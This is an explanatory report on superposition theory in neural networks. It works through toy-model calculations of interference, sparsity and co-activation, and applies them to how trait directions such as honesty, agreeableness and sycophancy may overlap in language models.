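# What superposition theory predicts about interference between personality and value features in language models

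## Features, trait directions and superposition

Superposition means that a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that the network represents, such as a text being in French or the speaker being agreeable. When features outnumber dimensions, they have to share dimensions, so activity in one feature alters the value read out for another. This is called interference.

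Researchers developed the theory using very small networks and artificial data, and it deals mostly with features that are rarely active. Traits and values seem to be active more often, because a large language model, the type of network behind chat assistants, can be agreeable or curt, candid or flattering, on almost any subject. Researchers can also find such traits inside a model and strengthen or weaken them, which raises the question of what else changes when they do.

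### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in current models, and each layer updates this vector in turn. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

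Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the vector after any layer equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention modules make some of the additions, bringing in information from other tokens, and small networks that work on each position separately make the rest.

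Individual coordinates in the residual stream have no special role. If the whole space were rotated and the surrounding weights adjusted to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to have its own meaning, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, and that the contributions of different features add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, brought the term into general use. In their notation W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is the feature's current value, so that the activation vector is

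h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + …

Working out whether a text is sarcastic may take complex, nonlinear computation. The hypothesis is only that the network represents the result linearly, as a direction. This helps later computation because a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a direction in one step.

To read a feature, one takes the inner product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. When two directions are scaled to length one, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

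Researchers dispute how much of a model this picture describes. A strong version of the hypothesis covers all features, but it has known counterexamples. For instance, some models place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. A weak version covers only some features. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object that this version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not among the features it covers. They propose testing the claim for one named model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. The positive findings they list include honesty, truthfulness, sycophancy and political leaning, so the hypothesis has direct support for several of the properties that matter here, in the models studied. Showing that a model uses a property to produce its output requires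 an intervention because, as Lee and colleagues warn, an observer may be able to read the property from the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

### Superposition and interference

A layer with m dimensions can have at most m mutually orthogonal directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models represent far more features than that, so some feature directions must overlap.

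A plane shows why. Two directions can stand at right angles in it, but every further direction is a mixture of those two and so leans towards or away from at least one of them. The most even arrangement of three directions puts them 120 degrees apart, and each pair then has a cosine of −1/2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this arrangement as a worked example. Suppose each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and someone reads all three:

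| Features that are on | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is on, its reading is correct, but the readings for the other two are negative when they should be zero. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of neuron, removes these errors because it outputs zero for any negative input. When two features are on, each appears at half its true strength. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and the vector is the same as if none were on, so no method of reading can distinguish the two cases.

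For directions of length one the general rule is

reading of feature i = x_i + the sum, over every other feature j, of x_j (W_i · W_j)

The sum is the interference. A feature contributes to it only if its direction overlaps with W_i and it is active at the time.

Overlap need not be large in a space with many dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a classical result that the largest overlap between any two of d unit vectors in m dimensions is at least √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))). This gives 1/2 for three directions in a plane, as above, and about 0.015 for 40,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. The bound is only a minimum, and many small overlaps can add up when many features are active together. Still, Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*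 (2026) extends this result to features that a later layer must also be able to read linearly. A shortage of dimensions alone therefore gives little reason to expect a cosine of several tenths between two particular traits.

The harm done by interference depends on the features' density and importance. The density p of a feature is the probability that it is active on a given input, and its sparsity is S = 1 − p. Two independent features are active together on 0.01% of inputs if each has a density of 1%, and on 81% if each has a density of 90%. A feature's importance is the weight that its errors carry in the training loss. Elhage and colleagues write this loss as the sum of I_i (x_i − x'_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i, x_i is its true value and x'_i is the value that the network recovers.

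Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Its best-known sign is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can have other causes, even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

### How researchers extract a trait direction

In a toy network the experimenter knows every W_i. In a language model nobody does, and researchers estimate the direction of a trait from a contrast. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow a typical procedure. To find a direction for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness, they have the model answer under prompts that call for the trait and under prompts that call for its opposite. They use 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. A second model grades each answer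 from 0 to 100 on whether it shows the intended behaviour and whether it is coherent, and the researchers discard answers that fail either test. They then average the residual-stream activations at one layer over the words of the remaining answers, separately for each side, and subtract:

trait direction = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the trait direction to the residual stream at the chosen layer while the model generates text. A positive multiple should produce more of the trait and a negative one less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, because adding too large a vector makes the text incoherent. According to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), other methods differ mainly in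 how many contrasting examples they use and in the layer and token positions at which they read the activations.

Researchers have applied this recipe to several kinds of traits and values. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (*Activation-Space Personality Steering*, 2025) extract directions for the Big Five, psychology's standard personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they contrast texts that show a high level of it with texts that show a low level.

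Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a direction for altruism from the answers that a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, gave to 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and non-altruistic instructions. They tested it in the Dictator Game, where one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The unsteered model gave $15 on average; with the altruism direction added at three times its original length, it gave up to $55. Subtracting the direction had a weaker and less regular effect, and strong subtraction even raised the gifts. Sun and Zhang suspect that altruism and selfishness do not lie on one line in the model, which is a reason for caution with methods that assume a trait and its opposite do.

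The choice of contrast matters most for honesty. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), one version of the recipe compares a sycophantic answer with an honest answer to the same question. Adding the resulting direction makes the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it promotes honest responses. Because this contrast defines honesty and sycophancy as opposites along one direction, it cannot show whether the model represents them separately.

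A trait direction can also combine several features. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two average activations is also a sum of feature directions. Each feature contributes in proportion to how much its average activity differs between the two sets of answers. If altruistic answers also happen to be warmer or longer, the altruism direction includes warmth or length as well.

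### Why traits are a puzzle for the theory

Superposition is useful when features are rarely active, because they then seldom interfere with each other. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), sparse features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Agreeableness and honesty both seem to be frequent, since they matter as much in a reply about tax law as in one about a broken friendship. Honesty also seems to be safety-critical.

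Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, go further, arguing that trait directions shape behaviour in most contexts, if not all. In one of their examples, researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When the model was later asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. Beckmann and Butlin attribute the change to a shift along a general "evil" direction, because they think such narrow training is unlikely to have created malicious answers about dinner guests from nothing.

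Researchers who compare trait directions often find that they overlap. If traits were active nearly all the time, we might expect a network to represent each one in its own dimension, since 40 traits would take up only 1% of a 4,000-dimensional space. One possible explanation for the overlap is that traits are active less often than that. Steering and fine-tuning can switch a trait on in any context, which shows that its direction can matter anywhere, but the underlying feature may still be inactive for most of an ordinary conversation.

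The cosine between two trait directions measures their overlap for a given model, layer and extraction method. The cause of the overlap is harder to establish. The model may have too few dimensions to keep the directions separate, or the prompts used to extract them may shift the same features. Related features may also align because they are related, a possibility that *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) faults earlier work for neglecting. The overlap may even be useful to the network, since in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) features that tend to occur together can reinforce each other's readings.

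Editing one trait can affect others. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) states that when features share directions, modifying one "inevitably perturbs others". For the readings, this follows from arithmetic. Adding a shift of size a along one direction changes the reading along another by a times their cosine, which is zero only if the two are orthogonal. The effect on behaviour depends on what later layers do with the changed readings. They may filter out a small shift. They may also combine two orthogonal features in a single computation, so that editing one alters how the other shows in the text.

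## How sparsity and importance decide whether a feature shares a dimension

When a network has no free dimension for a feature, storing it anyway lowers the loss by letting the network recover that feature, but raises the loss by adding interference. Features share dimensions when the first effect is larger. Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough that both effects can be measured, and its only task is to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list.

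### The toy model

The input x is a list of n feature values. The network multiplies it by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n. It then uses the same matrix, transposed, to read the values back:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the feature direction W_i, and entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the inner product W_i · W_j. The bias b has one number per feature, which the network adds just before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the importance-weighted squared error.

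The data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is active when its value is above zero. In the basic experiments, the features are independent and all have the same density, p = 1 − S.

### Feature benefit and interference

Suppose for a moment that the network has no ReLU. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

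Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. They call the first sum feature benefit. It shrinks as a feature's direction grows from length zero, where the network ignores the feature, to length one, where it recovers the feature in full. The second sum is interference. In a linear network it always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the m most important features at right angles and ignores the others.

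The ReLU changes the second sum. Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by the number of active features and look at those with exactly one. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the loss is

I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

where the sum now runs over every other feature j. All of those features are really zero, so the ReLU corrects any negative reading, as it did for the three directions in a plane, and negative overlap costs nothing on such an input. A small positive overlap can be harmless too, if the bias is negative enough to cancel it. But a negative bias also lowers the reading of feature j when j really is active, so the network pays for it elsewhere. Independent features that share space should therefore lean away from each other where they can.

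The advantage disappears when several features are active at once, and density determines how often that happens. With 20 independent features at a density of 1%, about 91% of inputs with any active feature have exactly one. At a density of 50%, only about one input in 52,000 has exactly one active feature.

### What the trained networks did

The smallest demonstration has five features of different importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the trained network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented all but the least important feature, as two antipodal pairs. The two features in each pair shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five features, arranged as a pentagon.

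Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. On fully dense data, the network behaved like a linear one and stored the five most important features at right angles. As the data became sparser, the less important features began to share dimensions, mostly in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept their own. Every feature shared a dimension only at high sparsity. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

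To separate the effects of density and importance, the researchers reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the network ignores the second feature, gives it the only dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions as an antipodal pair. The borders are mostly sharp, so a small change in density or importance can switch a feature from one arrangement to another.

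They also calculated the loss of the three corresponding solutions, W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1], and mapped which had the lowest loss, producing a similar diagram. The exact borders may not apply to other networks. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the experiments and reported, in a comment published with the paper, that other activation functions gave quite different diagrams.

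### Two features and one dimension, worked through

The following calculation is worked here from the definitions above, for two independent features with the same density p.

Take the antipodal pair first, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The hidden value is x_1 − x_2, and the two readings are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If at most one feature is active, both readings are exact. If both are active and x_1 is the larger, feature 1 reads as x_1 − x_2 and feature 2 reads as zero. Each reading is then too low by x_2. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

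loss from sharing = p² (I_1 + I_2) / 6

Now suppose that the network gives the dimension to feature 1 and drops feature 2. Its best constant guess for feature 2 is the average value, p/2, which the bias can supply. The remaining error is the variance of the feature, the mean square p/3 minus the squared mean p²/4:

loss from dropping = I_2 (p/3 − p²/4)

Let r = I_2/I_1 be the relative importance of feature 2, and let it be at most 1, since otherwise the network would drop feature 1 instead. Sharing has the lower loss when

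p < 4r / (2 + 5r)

When the two features are equally important, the threshold is 0.57. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the threshold falls to 0.16. The table gives the losses, with I_1 = 1.

| Density p | Sharing, r = 1 | Dropping, r = 1 | Sharing, r = 0.1 | Dropping, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 0.0018 | 0.0031 |
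| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.098 | 0.149 | 0.010 |

Sharing a dimension causes loss only when both features are active, so the loss rises with p², where p is the density, or the probability that a feature is active. The loss from dropping a feature rises roughly with p at first and then levels off. If the features are equally important, sharing loses about a hundredth as much as dropping at a density of 1%, but nearly three times as much at 90%.

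Importance lowers the threshold because both readings are wrong by the same amount whenever the two features interfere. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the error in its reading accounts for most of the loss.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) derives the benefit and the penalty of adding an antipodal partner for feature values with any mean and spread. Its formulas reduce to the two formulas above when the values are uniform between 0 and 1 and importance is equal. The calculation here fixes the bias of the antipodal pair at zero and the length of both directions at one. Training can adjust these, which can only make sharing more favorable, so the true border between sharing and dropping lies at or above the calculated densities.

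Whether features should share a dimension also depends on the kind of values they take. Shi and colleagues work the same example for features that are either 0 or 1. Sharing then loses 2p² in total, while dropping one feature and always reading it as 0 loses p, so sharing is better when the density p is below one half. If the network may guess the average instead of 0, dropping loses only p(1 − p) and the threshold falls to one third. Shi and colleagues also calculate that the antipodal readings recover 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at a density of 1% and zero at 50%.

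They also found that a readout without a ReLU can recover at most half the variance of each feature in such a pair, however sparse the features are. Sparsity helps only because the ReLU removes the negative readings. A researcher who reads a language model's activations with a plain inner product keeps those negative readings, and so may see interference that a later layer filters out.

The three-way comparison leaves out a fourth solution. In another comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature network without a bias exactly. When both features are dense and important, the best weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each. The network then stores the sum of the two features and outputs their average for both. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. At equal importance, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from dropping one feature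 when a bias supplies the mean. So even independent features can point the same way when they are dense and the network lacks a separate dimension for each. Blending is more advantageous when the features tend to be active together.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

With more than two features, a network can divide its dimensions in many ways. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share by its dimensionality,

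D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features project onto W_i. A feature at right angles to all others has D_i = 1, a member of an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/2, and a feature that the network ignores has D_i = 0. If all directions have length one, the formula becomes

D_i = 1 / (1 + the sum of the squared cosines with all other features)

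Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity "capacity" in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and prove that the features' shares add up to at most the number of dimensions, so giving one feature a whole dimension leaves less for the others.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The values of D_i clustered at certain fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Antipodal pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. These shapes often lie at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. *Spectral Superposition* proves that features in this toy model fall into such separate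 groups when they use up all the available capacity.

If language models were organised this way, editing one feature would change the readings of only a small group of features. But Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that the neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes an experiment that varies the density of a single feature, which is the paper's closest experiment to the case of a trait. A network stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each with a density of 5%, and their directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was active more often than the others, the other four directions moved away from it. When it was active less often, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the other four formed two antipodal pairs and the network stopped storing the rare feature.

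Using two dimensions made the results easy to draw but the best solution hard to find. Training often stopped at a worse one, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. A real network gets only one training run, so it may keep an arrangement that is suboptimal under the theory.

Guo and colleagues find the same tendency on a much larger scale. They train the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features. If the hidden layer is too narrow, the network drops features, starting with the rarest. If the layer is wide enough, the network stores them all, but according to their analysis, more frequent features occupy more of the space and receive less interference. The lengths of the trained directions change with frequency as the analysis predicts.

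However, Guo and colleagues varied the densities only moderately. In one of their main settings, with ten features active on an average input, the power law they used implies that even the most frequent feature is active on only about 0.5% of inputs. Their results confirm the direction of the effect among sparse features, but the experiments did not include a feature that is active most of the time among thousands of rare ones.

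### Why density hurts when many features overlap

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is more likely to have many small overlaps with other features than one exact opposite. A second calculation, also done for this report, shows how density affects the total interference.

Suppose that a feature overlaps with 100 others. Each cosine is 0.1 in size, with a random sign, and the other features are independent, each with density p and values between 0 and 1 when active. The interference is a sum of 100 terms of the form ±0.1 x_j. Because the signs are random, the terms cancel on average and only their squares add up:

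mean squared interference = 100 × 0.1² × p/3 = p/3

The root-mean-square interference, a measure of its typical size, is the square root of this, or about 0.06 at a density of 1% and 0.41 at a density of 50%. The feature's own value averages 0.5 when it is active, so the interference is a small error at the lower density but nearly as large as the feature's value at the higher one, even though the directions and their cosines are the same in both cases.

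Dense features can add a constant amount to the reading, which the bias can subtract. The remaining variation has a mean square of p/3 − p²/4. Subtracting the constant hardly changes the interference at a density of 1% but lowers it to 0.32 at 50%. If all 100 features are always active, the remaining interference is about 0.29, equal to the variation in an always-active feature itself. So the lasting interference comes from variation in the features' values. A bias could remove all the interference from a feature that was always on at the same strength, and the network would not need to give that feature a dimension.

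The squared cosines in this example add up to 1, so D_i is 1/2, the same as in an antipodal pair. Dimensionality describes only the geometry, so a D_i that is harmless among sparse features can be very damaging among dense ones.

The toy model may exaggerate the damage because it must read each feature along the same direction it uses to store that feature. Shi and colleagues show that a linear reader with separate directions can do better. When the storage directions are evenly spread and the features have equal variance, the error falls by a factor of n/m, the number of features per dimension. A language model's later layers have their own reading weights, so they could do this too. But if the features vary independently, even the best linear reader loses the equivalent of n − m features, because the hidden layer has only m dimensions.

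Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for whole networks. In their approximation, the variance of the interference is proportional to the number of active features. The width a network needs to store all its features grows almost in proportion to that number. Once the network is wide enough, the loss from interference grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

### One dense, important feature

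So far the two features in the worked example have had the same density. A trait such as honesty would be a dense feature among many rare ones, so it helps to let the densities differ. If feature 1 has density p_1 and feature 2 has density p_2, the loss from sharing becomes p_1 p_2 (I_1 + I_2)/6, and dropping feature 2 costs I_2 (p_2/3 − p_2²/4). When feature 2 is very rare, sharing wins if

p_1 < 2r / (1 + r)

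A feature that is active 90% of the time should share its dimension with a rare feature only if the rare one is at least 0.82 times as important. If the rare feature is a tenth as important, the more frequent one would have to be active less than 18% of the time to share a dimension with it.

When the features are equally important, this leaves a small advantage for sharing even if feature 1 is nearly always active. The advantage disappears when the rare feature can share a dimension with another rare feature instead. For example, a model might have two dimensions for three equally important features, one with a density of 90% and two with a density of 1%. The loss is about 0.00003 if the two rare features form an antipodal pair and the dense one has its own dimension, but 0.003, or 90 times as much, if the dense feature is paired with a rare one. A language model presumably has many rare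 features that it could pair with each other, so a dense feature would be among the last to share.

Density also affects how much loss the model incurs by dropping a feature. For a feature of importance 1, this loss is 0.003 at a density of 1% and peaks at 0.11 at a density of two thirds. It then falls to 0.08 for a feature that is always active, since its value still varies between 0 and 1. A dense feature therefore adds more loss than a sparse one, whether the model drops it or overlaps it with another feature.

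Scherlis and colleagues get a similar result from a different toy model, which they can solve exactly. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squared feature values with fewer neurons than features, and each feature's weight serves as its importance. In the best solution, giving any of the features that share dimensions a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount. The most important features each get a full dimension, and the least important get nothing.

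Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is a statistic that is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A feature that is +1 or −1 on a fraction p of inputs and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 1/p, so it can share a dimension if p is below one third. A feature that is always active and follows a bell curve has a kurtosis of exactly 3, so it gets a whole dimension or none.

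A sparse feature can get a dimension to itself if it is important enough. Scherlis and colleagues consider N features in D dimensions, with all features equally important except one. That feature gets a full dimension, however sparse the features are, if it is at least (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of the others. For 40,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, this threshold is about 10. All the features in this model have the same distribution, so it does not cover the case of one dense feature among sparse ones. Nobody has measured the importance of honesty or agreeableness on this scale.

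In all the toy models, a feature that is dense, important and independent of the others should have a D_i close to 1 and a cosine close to zero with every other stored feature. Any remaining overlap should be mostly with rare features and mostly negative. If the feature is dense but unimportant, the network may not store it at all.

If two traits both met these conditions, their directions should be at right angles. A cosine of several tenths between agreeableness and honesty would mean that at least one condition fails. Independence is the most doubtful condition, since a speaker who shows one of these traits may well be more likely to show the other.

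## What co-activation changes: separate, side by side or merged

Independent features that share space should point partly away from each other. Elhage and colleagues describe a different pattern for features that tend to be active together. A toy network stores these features at right angles if it has enough room, and side by side if it has less. With less room still, it merges them into one direction that represents only what they have in common. Features that never occur together end up pointing in opposite directions.

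The predicted arrangement of the honesty and agreeableness directions therefore depends on how much room the model has to represent them, as well as on the tendency of honest speakers to be agreeable.

### Training on sets of features

To make features co-active, Elhage and colleagues grouped them into sets that turn on and off together. With probability S, every feature in a set is zero. Otherwise all of them are active, each with an independent value between 0 and 1. They give the example of an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. For features that exclude each other, the whole set is again zero with probability S, but otherwise exactly one feature is active.

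| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 sets of 2 co-active features | 2 | The two features in each set lie at right angles |
| 2 sets of 2 mutually exclusive features | 2 | The two features in each set point in opposite directions |
| 3 sets of 2 co-active features | 2 | The six directions form a hexagon, with the features of each set side by side |
| 2 sets of 10 co-active features | 10 | The ten features in each set lie nearly at right angles to one another |

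Four features cannot all be orthogonal in two dimensions, so some must overlap. In the network with two co-active pairs, only features from different pairs overlapped. Overlap within a pair would cause interference every time that pair was active, while overlap between pairs causes it only when both are active. At a density of 5%, that is one in twenty of the times a given pair is active.

With three pairs in the plane, each pair could still form a right angle, but some features from different pairs would then lie within 45 degrees of each other and raise each other's readings. The network instead formed a regular hexagon, in which the closest directions are 60 degrees apart, with partners next to each other. Each feature then has two neighbors at 60 degrees, its partner and a feature from another pair, so half of the positive overlap is between features that are on at the same time anyway.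 Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form such a hexagon.

In the largest of these experiments, 20 features shared ten dimensions. There was superposition in the network as a whole, but almost none within either set. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If language models are organized the same way, features that are active in the same kind of text may hardly interfere with one another, even though each overlaps with features active in other kinds of text.

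Traits fit this picture only partly. If honesty and agreeableness are active together throughout a conversation, they belong to the same set and should be nearly orthogonal. But a feature that is active in almost every text will sooner or later be active at the same time as any feature it overlaps with. A trait this dense therefore needs a direction that is nearly orthogonal to those of all other features, which takes up more of the model's capacity than a place in a local basis.

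Mutually exclusive features are the easiest to store. An antipodal pair causes errors only when both of its features are active, so mutually exclusive features can share a dimension without loss at any density. A model that represents honesty and deceit as two features could therefore put them at opposite ends of one line. It could also give them separate dimensions without loss if it had dimensions to spare. This is consistent with Sun and Zhang's suspicion that altruism and selfishness do not lie on one line.

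Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found the same separation of co-active features in a network with a different task. The network picks the class with the most evidence in the input, with seven classes compressed into two dimensions. Training penalizes wrong classifications instead of errors in each feature's value. When the researchers made the inputs of two classes switch on together, the directions of those classes ended up at right angles, while the rest of the arrangement varied between training runs. The tendency toward right angles therefore also occurs in networks that don't have to reconstruct every feature.

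### Merging as density rises

Elhage and colleagues returned to the three co-active pairs in two dimensions and varied the density. As it rose, the pairs merged one after another:

| Density p (approximate) | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | No pair merges |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merges |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merge |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merge |
| Above 0.5 | The solution resembles principal component analysis |

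Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes data by the few directions along which they vary most. For two co-active features a and b, the main direction is their scaled sum, (a + b)/√2. A network that merges the features stores this sum and discards the difference, (a − b)/√2.

Density determines how often several pairs compete for the same two dimensions. The hidden vector's two entries have to represent two values when one pair is active and four when two pairs are. Among inputs with at least one active pair, two or more pairs are active in 5% of cases at a density of 0.05, 27% at 0.25 and 57% at 0.5. The thresholds in the table apply to a design with three features per dimension and would shift in another design.

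The complete collapse onto one point is also partly due to the experiment's design. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, it happens because all the principal components in this experiment carry a significant share of the variance. The three sums matter equally, and two dimensions are too few even for them, so there is no room for the differences. In real text, a few broad patterns often account for much of the variation, and a network that stores those patterns can give related features distinct but neighboring directions.

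The same paper describes a less obvious kind of partial merging. Its networks compress lists of the words that occur in passages from Wikipedia. When space is short, a rare word's direction may lie near those of words with related meanings, even though the network recovers less than 30% of the rare word's own variance. The direction then mostly reflects which words it occurs with. A trait direction could likewise be meaningful, in that it lies close to the traits one would expect, even if the model retained little that was specific to that trait.

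Merging can also be a stage of training. In one run, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three hidden dimensions on two sets of three co-active features. It first learned a PCA-like solution that merged features, then later split them apart. Each feature ended up opposite one from the other set. Other runs took different routes, and some reached a separated arrangement directly. Two traits could therefore share an axis in a language model because training ended, or the incentive to separate them disappeared, before the model had separated them.

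### Two co-active features and one dimension

The earlier two-feature calculation shows why merging helps. Suppose the two features are equally important, with I = 1 for each, and always switch on together, with probability p. Their values when active are still independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

For independent features, an antipodal pair with W = [1, −1] and zero bias lost p²/3, because errors arose only when both features happened to be active. Co-active features cause the same errors every time they are on, so p² becomes p:

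loss from the antipodal pair = p/3

Dropping feature 2 costs the same as before, again with the bias supplying its average value:

loss from dropping = p/3 − p²/4

To merge the features, the network uses W = [1/√2, 1/√2] with zero bias. Both readings are then (x_1 + x_2)/2, and each is wrong by half the difference between the values. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each reading contributes p/24:

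loss from merging = p/12

| Density p | Antipodal pair | Dropping one | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.098 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Of these three solutions, merging has the lowest loss at every density below 1. At a density of 1%, the antipodal pair's loss is 100 times what it was for independent features, which removes its advantage. With a second dimension, the network could store both features at right angles with no loss.

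The ranking does not depend on setting the bias to zero. Merging keeps only the sum of the two values, and half the sum is the best possible estimate of each given that sum, so another bias would make merging worse. A positive bias helps the antipodal pair when the features are on but produces an error when they are off. Even with the best bias and length, the pair matches merging only at p = 1.

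Features merge at every density here, but in the hexagon experiment they don't merge at low density. This is because two directions on a line can only coincide or oppose each other, while a plane also has room for them side by side.

Merging makes some states indistinguishable. If honesty and agreeableness shared one axis in this way, a speaker with 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for agreeableness would produce the same hidden value as one with 0.5 for both. No later layer could recover the difference from that axis.

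The last rows of the table matter most for traits. As the density approaches 1, merging loses its advantage over dropping a feature, because features that are nearly always on are usually active together even if they are independent. Two features with a density of 1% can be active together up to 100 times as often as chance would predict, but at a density of 90% the maximum is only 1.1 times.

The loss from merging also depends on how the features' values are related. If the values have a correlation of ρ when the features are active, merging loses p(1 − ρ)/12. For two traits that are always on and correlated at 0.8, this is a fifth of the loss from dropping one. If the values of two such traits tend to move in opposite ways, the network loses less by storing their difference, which puts the traits in opposite directions. The quantity to measure for dense traits is therefore the correlation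 between their values. The experiments with co-active sets held this correlation at zero, so they don't cover features whose values are correlated.

Squared error encourages merging in other networks too. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to break a model's activations into rarely active parts called latents. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two features with orthogonal directions. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them cleanly. When the less frequent feature could occur only alongside the more frequent one, the latent also learned some of the less frequent feature's direction. Its cosine similarity with that direction was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the more frequent feature's direction. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent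 included a negative component of the less frequent feature's direction.

When the features were merely positively correlated, a strong enough penalty on activity prevented the mixture. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features. As in the calculation, correlation caused a mixture only when there were too few places to store the features.

### Two opposite predictions for traits

Suppose honest speakers in a model's training text are usually agreeable too. If the model has room for both traits, the toy results predict nearly orthogonal directions, however strong the correlation. The model would have learned the correlation, but the cosine between the directions would not show it. If the model lacks room, the toy results predict that the traits share one axis, with a cosine close to 1, so an edit along that axis would move both. Side-by-side directions are the intermediate case, with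 a cosine of several tenths.

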